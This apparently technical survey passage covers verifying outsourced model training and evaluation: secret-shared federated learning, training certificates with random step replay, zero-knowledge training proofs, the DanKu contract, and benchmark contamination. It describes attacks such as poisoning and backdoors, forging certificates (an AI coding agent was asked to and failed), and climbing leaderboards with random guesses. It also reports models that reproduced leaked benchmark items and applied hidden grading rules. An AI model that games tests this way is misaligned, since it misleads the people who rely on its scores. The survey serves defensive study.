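*WW-FL* (Marx, Wehrle and colleagues, 2023) was the only system in the audit that fully supported all three checks on the executor's result: that it belongs to the current round, that the executor did the prescribed work, and that a failed check affects acceptance. A data owner splits each record into random-looking shares and sends them to different servers in a cluster. The servers in each cluster train a model together without reconstructing the data, and a second group of servers combines the models from many clusters. The model also stays in shares, so neither the owners nor any single server can read it.

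Owners can leave after sending their shares. They never handle the model, so a dishonest owner can poison its data but can't send a manipulated update. Over 500 rounds, an owner would upload an expected total of 3.31 MB for handwritten digits or 9.86 MB for CIFAR-10 images.

The servers do far more work. One round of training a small digit-recognition network in one cluster took 315 seconds, compared with 0.07 seconds without protection, and the servers exchanged 5.28 GB. At that speed, 500 rounds would take almost 44 hours.

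WW-FL reached 85.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds, while ordinary federated learning reached 65.95%. Marx and colleagues attribute the difference to pooling the data of ten owners in each cluster. They also followed an earlier recommendation to use a batch size and learning rate ten times larger for WW-FL, so the tuning may explain part of the difference.

Poisoned data still lowered WW-FL's accuracy, though never below that of ordinary federated averaging. When 20% of the owners on average had false labels, ordinary averaging fell below 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The servers can run FLTrust, a defence against poisoned data, on the hidden models, but this took about 29 minutes per aggregation, compared with 0.023 seconds for plain averaging. Marx and colleagues concluded that WW-FL doesn't strictly need such a defence.

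The prototype assumes that two servers follow the protocol and that a third, which supplies random numbers, is trustworthy. The general design allows stronger protocols that guard against cheating servers, but the reported overhead doesn't include them. An owner who worries about a lazy executor therefore gets less protection from the prototype than the audit's rating of the design suggests.

Owners must also trust that the servers in their cluster won't all collude. In the published version, Marx, Schneider and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who divides their data among the police, a court and a private company in their own country, but how safe that is depends on the country. The researchers expect the system to suit weak devices because the owner has little to do, but the audit found no measurements of memory or energy use on such a device.

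### VerifyVFL: checking gradients before using them

VerifyVFL (Hou and Zhang, 2025) leaves more of the learning with the owners. It is a system for vertical federated learning, in which the parties hold different features of the same samples (Ye, Shen and colleagues, *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, 2024). For example, a bank and a shop might hold different facts about the same customers.

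According to Alkharsh and colleagues, the owners send masked or encrypted values to an outside computing party, which calculates the gradients. They also attach homomorphic signatures, which let them check the result of a calculation on signed data, and they discard the gradients if the check fails. This check catches an executor that reverses or makes up a gradient, which the HMAC in Study II could not catch.

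However, the proof doesn't tie a result to the current round, so an executor might be able to return an old gradient with its old proof.

The system also relies on a trusted authority to supply the values owners use for checking, and on certain parties not colluding. Its formal proof covers the label-related values the executor sees in the verified calculation, but not what the executor could learn by linking many rounds. Owners must still mask their data, create signatures, check proofs and do some of the training, and nobody has measured whether a constrained device could do all of this.

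## Proving which data were used without publishing them: training certificates

When a worker keeps its training data private, the requester normally has to trust the worker's claim about which data it used. A training certificate is a record made during training that lets someone else check this claim without receiving the data or repeating the whole run. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that produces such certificates for language models. Liu and Sharma built it so that readers of research papers could check which data a model was trained on, but a requester could check a worker in the same way.

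The checker receives the starting weights, the finished model and the certificate. The trainer can keep its training method secret.

### What the certificate records

The trainer runs its own code next to an attesting program, which builds the certificate:

1. Before training, the program records hashes of the starting weights and the compiled training code, plus a one-time number that identifies the run.
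2. Before each step, it records a commitment to the batch of data, a compact fingerprint of the weights, and a hash of the optimiser's state, meaning the running averages that methods such as Adam keep.
3. The trainer carries out the step, and the program records the new fingerprint and hash.
4. The program makes a random draw. With probability $q$, it repeats the step with the declared code and data and compares the results.
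5. It signs the record, which includes a hash of the record before it.

The draw comes after the step, so the trainer can't behave honestly only when it expects a check. It also can't rewrite an old record, because the later ones would no longer match. Each key signs one record and then expires.

Since the training code stays secret, a trainer could try to hide extra training data inside it. The program therefore measures the size of the compiled code, which limits how much data the code could contain.

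### How many false steps escape replay

If the program replays each step with probability $q$, the probability that $k$ false steps all escape is

$$(1-q)^k$$

Liu and Sharma mostly use $q = 0.01$. A single false step then goes undetected 99% of the time. With 100 false steps, all go undetected about 37% of the time, and with 300, about 5% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for random tests that miss a backdoor, except that here the trainer chooses $k$.

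In the experiments on data tampering, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through training. A trainer could instead put it all in one batch, leaving only a 1% chance that any of it would be replayed. Later training might undo the effect of that batch, but less training would follow if the batch came near the end.

A trainer could also start again after a failed run, so the checker allows one attempt per one-time number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma add that retrying would be impractical because it would take 100 full runs on average to get a false one through. But the expected number of runs is $1/(1-q)^k$, which is only 2.7 for 100 false steps and about 20 for 300. The one-attempt rule is therefore essential, and the checker has to notice if a trainer keeps asking for new numbers.

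### What the fingerprint adds

Replay alone would not catch a trainer who completed an honest step, swapped in different weights, and continued from those. The fingerprint at the end of each step must match the one at the start of the next, so a swap would normally show up even if the program replayed neither step. The checker can also calculate the finished model's fingerprint and look for it in the certificate.

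The program makes the fingerprint by multiplying each row of weights by a few fixed random vectors. Suppose a row has two weights, 2 and 5, and the only vector is (0.6, 0.8). The fingerprint is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. Raising the first weight by 0.4 changes the fingerprint to 5.44. To hide the change, the trainer would also have to lower the second weight by 0.3. In general, with $l$ random vectors, a hidden change must alter at least $l+1$ weights in any row it touches.

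This matters because a replay doesn't compare all the weights. It compares the fingerprints, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If a false step leaves the optimiser state correct and hides from the fingerprint, only the chosen weight can expose it. The probability that the step escapes is then at most about

$$1 - q\,\frac{m}{M}$$

where $m$ is the number of weights altered and $M$ is the total. A hidden change to nearly every weight gets caught almost as often as any other false step. If the change affects 1% of the weights, the chance of catching it falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and it would take about 30,000 such steps to reach a 95% chance of detection.

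The formula $(1-q)^k$ is therefore too optimistic in the worst case. Ordinary training on undeclared data would change most weights and disturb the fingerprint, so the formula should be about right for a trainer that makes no effort to hide that data. A very small hidden change could go undetected almost every time, but the model probably couldn't learn much from it.

### Cost and tests against cheating

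Liu and Sharma ran the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With 2.02 billion parameters on two graphics processors, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The system performs best when the processors have to wait for each other, because it can copy data while they wait.

The certificate grows with the training run, but the checker can read it as a stream on one ordinary processor core without storing it all.

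In tests that replayed 1% of training steps, the system almost always caught trainers that replaced, added or removed enough training text for an effective poisoning attack. The detection rates closely matched the theory. An older statistical method, which looks for signs that a model has memorised its declared data, couldn't reliably detect additions, because a model can memorise all its declared data and still have learned from other data.

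In another test, an attacker completed an honest run and then altered the finished 100-million-parameter model. The attacker tried to change the model's answers on chosen texts without changing its ordinary behaviour or fingerprint, and made changes only in directions that shouldn't affect the fingerprint. The fingerprint still exposed every altered model in the results. Rounding errors may partly explain this, because an exact calculation would miss changes in those directions. The certificate also contains an ordinary hash of each released model, which any alteration would change.

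### Included and excluded data

To find out whether the trainer used a particular text or left it out, a checker needs a way to search the certificate. The attesting program numbers the tokens (words or word fragments) in each batch and calculates a hash for every run of $L$ tokens. The checker hashes its own text the same way and looks for matches.

A match is good evidence that the text was in a declared batch. Showing that a text was absent is harder, because the checker also has to trust that the certificate lists every batch. One undeclared step could make the answer wrong, so an exclusion query depends on the replay and fingerprint checks for the whole run. A requester would use an exclusion query to look for test-set contamination.

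Even a complete certificate can't rule out every use of a text. The search finds only exact runs of tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation. The certificate also doesn't cover the starting model's earlier training. If a worker fine-tunes a model that someone else trained on a forbidden text, the certificate can correctly show that the worker never used that text.

### Whether the hashes hide the text

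The search hashes may reveal more than Liu and Sharma intend. If $d_r$ is the number of the token at position $r$, the hash of the run that starts there is

$$h_r = d_r a^{L-1} + d_{r+1} a^{L-2} + \dots + d_{r+L-1} \pmod p$$

for a fixed base $a$ and a large prime $p$. Multiplying this hash by $a$ and subtracting the result from the next one cancels all but two tokens:

$$h_{r+1} - a\,h_r = d_{r+L} - a^L d_r \pmod p$$

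A checker has to know $a$, $p$ and $L$ to search for anything. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, it could easily try each possible value of $d_r$ and see which one makes $d_{r+L}$ a valid token. If the certificate lists the hashes in order, as the paper's formula does, the checker could probably reconstruct the training text.

Passing each hash through a one-way function before publishing it would block this calculation and still allow matches. But anyone could guess a text and test the guess, because the hashes are meant to allow such checks. This is a risk for a hospital whose records are short and predictable, such as an age, a sex and a diagnosis code.

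### Trusting the attesting program

The replays run on the trainer's own machine, so the checker needs neither the training code nor much computing power. But the trainer controls that machine, including its memory and storage, and could sign any claim if it compromised the attesting program. The practical system therefore relies on an engineering assumption that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify that program without invalidating the certificate.

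Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code and hiding the cryptographic keys inside it. The program shares some of its working environment with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection there as "best-effort". They gave an AI coding agent the software and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours. They don't treat this test as a professional security audit, and a worker with a valuable contract could spend far longer trying to forge a certificate.

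The theoretical version avoids the assumption by using cryptographic proofs that the attesting program ran correctly. The reported overheads are for the practical version.

### From proof-of-learning to sealed replay

The idea of replaying selected steps comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method. As *OVIG* (2026) describes it, the trainer saves its batch indices and intermediate states, and a verifier repeats some of the updates. Computers often give slightly different results for the same training step, so the verifier has to accept small differences. According to *ReplayAudit*, such tolerances let a dishonest trainer accumulate small changes that each pass. A 2023 analysis, "Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think", attacked proof-of-learning.

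*ReplayAudit* instead requires replayed training steps to match the originals exactly. Its software reproduced all 2,100 steps it replayed on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. However, the verifier needed matching hardware, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took 13–50% longer. In one 100-step run, the team planted a false loss report, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. A random audit of ten steps caught the false update size and then stopped. Checking took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

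The auditor can save work by concentrating on steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two settings where the trainer had raised the learning rate. When the trainer had skipped updates, which looked normal in the records, this approach made the audit 38% longer. The researchers chose the number of checks knowing which steps were false, so a real auditor shouldn't expect the same savings.

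In *ReplayAudit*, the auditor sees the data and the intermediate models. This works when the auditor is a client who supplied the data, but not when the data are a hospital's private scans.

### Proofs that cover every step

If a trainer supplies a zero-knowledge proof of every step, nobody has to rely on random replay or on a program that the trainer might forge, but these proofs are slow to generate. Kaizen, one of the earlier proofs of training listed in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), took 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters.

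Fine-tuning is easier to prove because the trainer can freeze the original model and train only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step on a single example took 122–249 seconds, and committing to the values used in the calculation took another 156–554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds. Even for the smallest model, 1,000 such steps would take more than three days to prove.

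*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 16.8–31.2 seconds per training step. Proving one pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would then take 15 to 27 hours if the proofs ran one after another. Given how long Liao and colleagues needed for a single example, a requester shouldn't assume that the lower figures apply to models with billions of parameters.

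Before training, the trainer in this system commits to its dataset and to a manifest of sources, licences and settings. It then proves that each batch came from that dataset and each update followed the manifest. The arithmetic is approximate, which raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 2–3%. In a federated version, workers prove some of their steps and the requester checks a random subset, so the replay formula applies again.

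Liang and colleagues' October 2026 system proves how well a finished model scores on data the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. It doesn't prove the training itself, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. A good score can show that the model has learned something, but not which data it learned from.

| System | What a valid certificate shows | Scale | Reported cost to the trainer | What the checker doesn't see |
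|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Training probably used only the declared batches | 100 million to 2 billion parameters | Up to 1.19 times the running time at 2.02 billion | Training method; data, if the hashes hide them |
| Verifiable fine-tuning | Every step used committed data and agreed settings | LoRA ranks 8 and 16 (the size of the added matrices) | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step | Examples, gradients and, optionally, which examples each batch used |
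| zkLoRA | The calculations in every step were correct | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per one-example step, plus commitments | Examples, original weights and added matrices |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model gets a stated score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters; 13 billion | 41–59 seconds; 131 seconds | Weights and training data |

The zkLLMPoT times are for a 512-token test. Liang and colleagues estimated them by measuring the main operations separately on made-up inputs and adding up the results. Committing to the weights took another 138–206 seconds for the smaller models, but a trainer has to do that only once per model.

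### Declared data can still be bad

A certificate can show that a worker used the data it declared, but not that the data are harmless or that anyone really collected them. Suppose a hospital relabels its ink-marked cancer slides as "clear", commits to them and trains exactly as agreed. Every hash matches and every replay gives the right result, so the certificate is valid even though the model has a backdoor. *ReplayAudit* explicitly leaves such data out of scope.

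Invented data would also pass the check. A hospital with 100 scans could make eight slightly altered copies of each and declare 900 scans. The copies would have different hashes, so the checker couldn't tell from the hashes alone that they came from the same patients.

Authenticating the source helps with this. For example, a scanner could sign each image it produces, and the worker could then prove that its images had valid signatures. But a signature shows only where the data came from. Similarly, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that software can prove that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it's raining. They add that a trustworthy source is often a good reason to trust its data.

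### Proving facts about hidden data

A worker can also prove a property of its dataset, such as the proportion of women in it, without revealing the records. Duddu, Das and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023).

The method that needs less computation infers the proportion from the model's first layer. The checker trains many models on data with known proportions, then trains a classifier to tell their first layers apart. On census data, with false acceptances limited to 5%, the classifier accepted every honest model trained on only women's records or no women's records. When about half the records were women's, it accepted only 13% of honest models. A dishonest trainer could also alter the first layer to get the result it wanted, although training the classifier on altered models made this harder.

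The other method is exact. As in WW-FL, the trainer splits its data into shares for separate servers, here two, which count the records together. Counting takes only about 0.01 GB of traffic. But a trainer could submit a balanced dataset for the count and train on a different one, so the servers also have to train the model on the shares they counted. For small networks, this training took 18–35 minutes and 229–1,438 GB of traffic. The method also requires the two servers to follow the protocol and not collude.

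Duddu and colleagues suggest using the test that needs less computation first, and the exact method for disputed cases or random spot checks. A training certificate could also reduce computation. It already ties a committed dataset to the model, so the property proof would only need to count the committed records. Akgül and colleagues combine a certificate and a property proof in this way, with provable limits on how many examples from each category the trainer may use. They report no violations of these limits.

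The hospital group could use such proofs to require a minimum number of slides from older scanners, or a plausible share of cancerous ones. If it required some faded slides, a worker that had left them all out would fail. But a worker could add a small backdoor without changing any of these proportions much. In the sketch experiment, a worker could have relabelled its patched drawings as donuts and still met a generous limit on donuts.

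The proofs also depend on the records being accurate. A count of slides marked "older scanner" will be inaccurate if the marks are wrong. Signed images would solve this, but they wouldn't verify the diagnoses, because a pathologist adds those later. To find false diagnoses, the group would need a second pathologist to examine a random sample of the slides, and the hospital would have to give that person access.

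## Keeping test data secret: a model-buying contract that reveals the tests last

A training certificate can show which data a worker used, but the requester still has to test the finished model. Workers who see the test data too early can train on it, but if they never see it, they have to trust that the requester scored their models fairly. *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts* (Kurtulmus and Daniel, 2018) describes DanKu, a system that lets strangers trade models without this trust. DanKu runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record that many computers keep jointly). Ethereum can also store smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules.

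### From sealed data to payment

1. The requester deposits a reward and divides its labelled data into groups of about five examples. It adds a random number to each group and publishes a hash of the result.
2. The contract randomly picks 80% of the groups for training and leaves the rest for testing.
3. The requester reveals the training groups, and the contract checks them against the hashes.
4. Workers train models and submit the weights before a deadline.
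5. After the deadline, the requester reveals the test groups, and the contract checks these too.
6. Workers have the contract score their models. It pays the worker with the best one, or returns the money if no model is good enough.

Workers can't overfit to the test data, because submissions close before anyone reveals it. The random numbers in the first step stop workers from guessing likely examples and checking them against the hashes.

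The hashes and the random split protect workers from the requester. Without them, a requester could publish correctly labelled scans for training, test on mislabelled ones, and keep the models without paying for them.

The split isn't perfectly random, because the contract derives it from recent entries on the blockchain. The requester has about a minute, or five entries, in which to start the draw, so it can wait for a split it likes. If there are $G$ groups and $T$ of them go to testing, its chance of getting one particular split is about

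$$P = \frac{5}{\binom{G}{T}}$$

This is 11% with ten groups and 0.103% with 20. But many splits may suit a dishonest requester. Suppose it mislabels four of 20 groups and wants at least three of them among the four test groups. Of the 4,845 possible splits, 65 achieve this, so its chance over five tries is about 6.5%.

If the requester never reveals the tests, the contract scores the models on the training data instead. It still pays a worker, but probably the one whose model memorised the training data best. Kurtulmus and Daniel call this fallback a last resort.

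### What the contract leaves open

The requester knows the tests from the start, and DanKu doesn't check identities. A dishonest requester could therefore train a model on the tests, submit it from a second account and win back its own reward. It would also get everyone else's models for free. Kurtulmus and Daniel don't include this attack in their list of threats. Hashes can't prevent it, so an independent party would have to hold the tests.

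The weights are public, so anyone can use the winning model without paying for it. A worker can also copy an early submission, train it a little further and beat the original. If two models are identical, the contract pays whoever submitted first, but that doesn't help against an improved copy. Workers could avoid being copied by publishing only a hash of their weights before the deadline, as the requester does with its tests. Public weights do let the requester scan the models for backdoors, which a random test would probably miss if the trigger is rare.

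Ethereum also limits how much a contract can compute and store. It charges a fee, called gas, for every operation, and in January 2018 a transaction could use about 8 million units. Storing one kilobyte took about 6 million units, and storing the MNIST digits would have cost around $302,500 at the time. Contracts also had no built-in support for fractions, so the demonstration used a simple network with whole-number arithmetic. A requester could store the data elsewhere and keep only its hashes on the blockchain, but running a tissue classifier in the contract would still have been impractical.

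### How scores reveal secret tests

DanKu gives out scores only after submissions close, so a worker can't use one score to improve its next attempt. Many competitions allow this. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, has a public leaderboard based on some of the hidden labels and uses the others for the final ranking.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a contestant could climb such a leaderboard without learning anything about the task. The contestant submits random sets of answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each example.

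Suppose the test has six scans, where 1 means cancerous and 0 means clear:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 | Scan 4 | Scan 5 | Scan 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Random guess A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Random guess B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |
| Random guess C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

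The three guesses are wrong on different scans, so a majority vote is right on every scan. The errors in real guesses can overlap, but each guess that scores above 50% contains a little information about the hidden labels. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the combined score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

By a rough calculation, 500 random submissions combined would score about 65% on the hospital group's 1,000 scans, and reaching the 92% threshold would take about 6,000. The worker wouldn't need to see the scans, because it could submit programs that assign a fixed random answer to each possible picture.

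Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score kept improving, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at about 50%. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was far too fine to stop the attack. With 4,000 labels, it would have to round to steps larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

The proposed remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The contestant then usually learns nothing from a random guess that scores slightly above 50%. In the simulation, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true scores. It also produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's method on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, so it doesn't seem to penalise honest contestants.

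A contestant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for each submission, as *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack, which relies on the Ladder revealing the actual score after each big improvement. The attacker looks for the feature responsible for each jump in the score and builds a model from those features.

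The Ladder's mathematical guarantee also requires a lot of data. With $n$ test examples, its worst-case error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes about a million examples. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the rate to $n^{-0.4}$ by adding randomness, which would reduce this to about 100,000 if we ignore constants. With the group's 1,000 scans, the original guarantee allows an error of about 0.1, which is too large to be useful for a threshold of 0.92.

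### Letting a worker repair a rejected model

A requester that only reports "pass" or "fail" still reveals something about its tests, which is why Wang and colleagues warn against letting a malicious worker repair a rejected model. A worker with five possible triggers in mind can submit a model with each in turn until one passes. Telling the worker which test examples the model got wrong would help it much more, since those examples might show which kinds of input the group thought to test.

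Repeated attempts also help workers with mediocre models. Suppose a model reliably gets 890 of the 1,000 scans right and 60 wrong, and effectively guesses on the other 50. It averages 915 correct answers, five short of the 920 needed to pass. If the worker retrains it with a different random seed before each attempt, which changes the guesses, each version has about a 10% chance of passing. The worker can expect to pass after about ten attempts with no real improvement in the model.

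The group could prevent this by using fresh scans after every rejection, but pathologists would have to label them. The SAT, an American college admission test, solves a similar problem by testing many students at once. It needed only seven versions for 1.8 million students in 2017, according to *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018). A requester could likewise set a few dates a year on which all workers submit their models.

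### Giving workers the tests

A requester might instead give the tests to the workers and ask for the results. Even if a worker reports the results truthfully, as Wang and colleagues assume, a high score may not show that the model works on other inputs, because a worker with the answers can store them in the model. Buchsbaum and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, then for any finite set of tests, some model gets every test right and everything else wrong.

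They compare this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. They also cite reports that some Fiat engines turned off their emission controls after 22 minutes, two minutes longer than the German test.

Something similar happened in a Kaggle contest to predict how quickly shelter animals would find homes. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the winning team had obtained test answers, probably by scraping a website, and hidden them in its code. The team used only some of the answers so that its score would look realistic, but still scored 0.912 out of 1. Without them, it would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. The team won $10,000, and the fraud came to light nine months later, when another contestant helped put the winning code to use. A requester that had bought only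 access to the model's predictions might never have discovered the fraud.

Some arrangements depend on a promise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's maths questions, and has the solutions to all but 50. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a statement in which Epoch AI acknowledged that it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. The 50 questions whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have at least allow a check, because a model that had memorised the others would probably do much worse on these.

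One clear advantage of sharing tests is that workers can find mistakes in them. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of a well-known set of programming tasks. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that could reject correct answers. Under DanKu, workers could spot such errors only after the requester revealed the tests, when it would be too late to fix them.

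### Contamination and selective reporting

Most language models train on so much text that test questions can end up in the training data by accident. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looked at 30 developers and found that only nine had published enough information to judge how much of the test data their models had trained on. An exclusion query on a training certificate could provide some of the missing information.

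*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence of leaked tests by letting four models continue writing after they had answered a test question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with their answers. A problem or question counted only if the reproduced text was not in the model's input.

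Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last. Two of the other models lost less than two points. This adjustment is harsh because a model might have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates how well it can program. New questions of the same difficulty would give a fairer estimate.

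Hidden tests may have leaked too. While solving nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned possible grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor did so on one task. In one musical task, when asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model might know the usual ranges of a choir, so this example alone is weak evidence of a leak. But in another audit that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites, Kimi K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after the auditors changed the task to contradict it, which is much harder to explain without a leak.

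A secret test set prevents only some of these problems. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five kinds of contamination and argue that it prevents just one, where the test items themselves enter the training data. A model may also have trained on:

- the sources behind the items
- later information that gives away the answers
- many other items with the same pattern

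In the fifth kind, the model finds the answers during the test, for instance by searching the web. The hospital group could have the first kind of problem if its secret slides came from patients whose other slides are in a worker's archive, so it would have to separate the two sets by patient.

Even uncontaminated tests give inflated scores if a developer tries many models and reports only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, let some large companies do this in private. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions added about 100 points to the top score. Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release, according to earlier research cited in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026). That paper also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring entries on another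 leaderboard and found a statistically significant gap in only three, even before correcting for hidden attempts.

DanKu has the same problem when many workers compete on a small test. Suppose 50 workers submit models that are each 80% accurate, with independent errors, and the contract tests them on 20 examples. The best score has a 97% chance of being 95% or higher. The requester would then pay for a model that is still only 80% accurate and scored higher by luck.

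### Paying according to a noisy test

DanKu pays one worker, and the others get nothing. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) studies a requester that hires a single worker and pays it according to its score. The requester can't see how much data the worker collects and may not know how accurate a model could be. It also has to choose its tests in advance and keep them from the worker until the model is finished, and DanKu's commitments would help prove that it did.

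In their model, a worker that collects $n$ examples produces a classifier with an expected accuracy of

$$1 - \theta - \frac{d}{n^p}$$

where $\theta$ is the lowest achievable error rate, $d$ reflects how complex the training method is, and $p$ determines how quickly more data helps. The proposed contract is linear, meaning that it pays a fixed amount $c$ times the measured accuracy. If the worker cares only about its average pay, random errors in the measurement don't affect its decision. Even one test example is enough. The requester pays $c$ if the model gets it right and nothing otherwise, so the expected payment is $c$ times the true accuracy.

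With a suitable $c$, the requester gets at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the benefit it would have if it knew $\theta$ and could see the worker's effort. Setting $c$ normally requires knowing $\theta$, but if data are cheap enough and the best achievable error is low enough, the same $c$ works for a range of $\theta$ values.

Suppose the hospital group values each percentage point of accuracy at $1,000, and a labelled scan costs the worker $5. Let $\theta = 0.05$, $d = 20$ and $p = 1$. The contract then sets $c$ at $25,000:

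| | Requester sees the worker's effort | Linear contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scans collected | 632 | 316 |
| Expected accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| Worker's cost | $3,162 | $1,581 |
| Expected payment | $3,162 | $22,169 |
| Value to the group after payment | $88,676 | $66,506 |

The group gets 75% of the ideal benefit, well above the guarantee. But it pays 14 times the worker's costs and gets half as many scans as would be ideal. A worker that submitted random guesses would still earn $12,500 on average. The guarantee looks good mainly because it counts the full value of the classifier, including the part anyone could provide by guessing.

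A single test also makes the payment a gamble. A small hospital might refuse a job that pays either $25,000 or nothing, so more tests would be fairer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues calculate that a requester can reduce the effect of measurement noise to $\varepsilon$ with about $\log(d/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ tests, while training a model to the same precision would take about $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is roughly 5,000 tests compared with 4 million training examples, ignoring constants. A requester with far more test data than it needs for measurement should consider training the model itself.

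If the contract runs for several rounds, the worker can recover its scores by dividing each payment by $c$. This is useful in the paper's model, because the worker learns what the requester wants. But if the requester reuses the same tests, a dishonest worker can use the scores to carry out the random-guess attack.

### Testing without revealing the model or the tests

Buchsbaum and colleagues propose secure computation when the worker wants to hide its model and the requester wants to hide its tests. As in WW-FL, separate servers work on random-looking shares of the model and the tests, so no server sees either. With three servers, the method stays secure even if one of them cheats.

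The experiment used a loan model made of 32 small decision trees, which took 48 facts about the customer as input. Applying it took 15.4 seconds on three Amazon servers, and each server exchanged about 125 MB with the others. If each test took that long, 1,000 tests would take a little over four hours. These figures are from 2018, and a deep network would need far more computation than these trees.

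Newer proof systems can handle much larger models but hide less. The system by Liang and colleagues would take roughly a minute per test for a language model with just over a billion parameters, but the worker has to see the test to produce the proof, so the requester would need new tests each time.

Secure computation hides the tests while the servers run them, but the result still reveals a little about them. Buchsbaum and colleagues therefore add noise to the score before comparing it with the threshold, and report only "pass" or "fail". In theory, $n$ tests can then evaluate nearly $n^2$ models, even if workers use earlier results to design later models. But their theorem requires about 180 million tests to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that models above 94% accuracy pass and those below 90% fail. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee to a requester with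 1,000 scans.

The requester still can't inspect the hidden model for backdoors. Workers can't inspect the tests either, so a requester could choose unfairly hard or mislabelled ones to avoid paying. Buchsbaum and colleagues leave this for future research. DanKu's random split would help. The requester could commit to all its data, let a random draw choose the test groups, and have the servers check the hashes without revealing the tests, although this would require more computation. The worker would also have to commit to its model, or it could pass the test with one model and deliver another.
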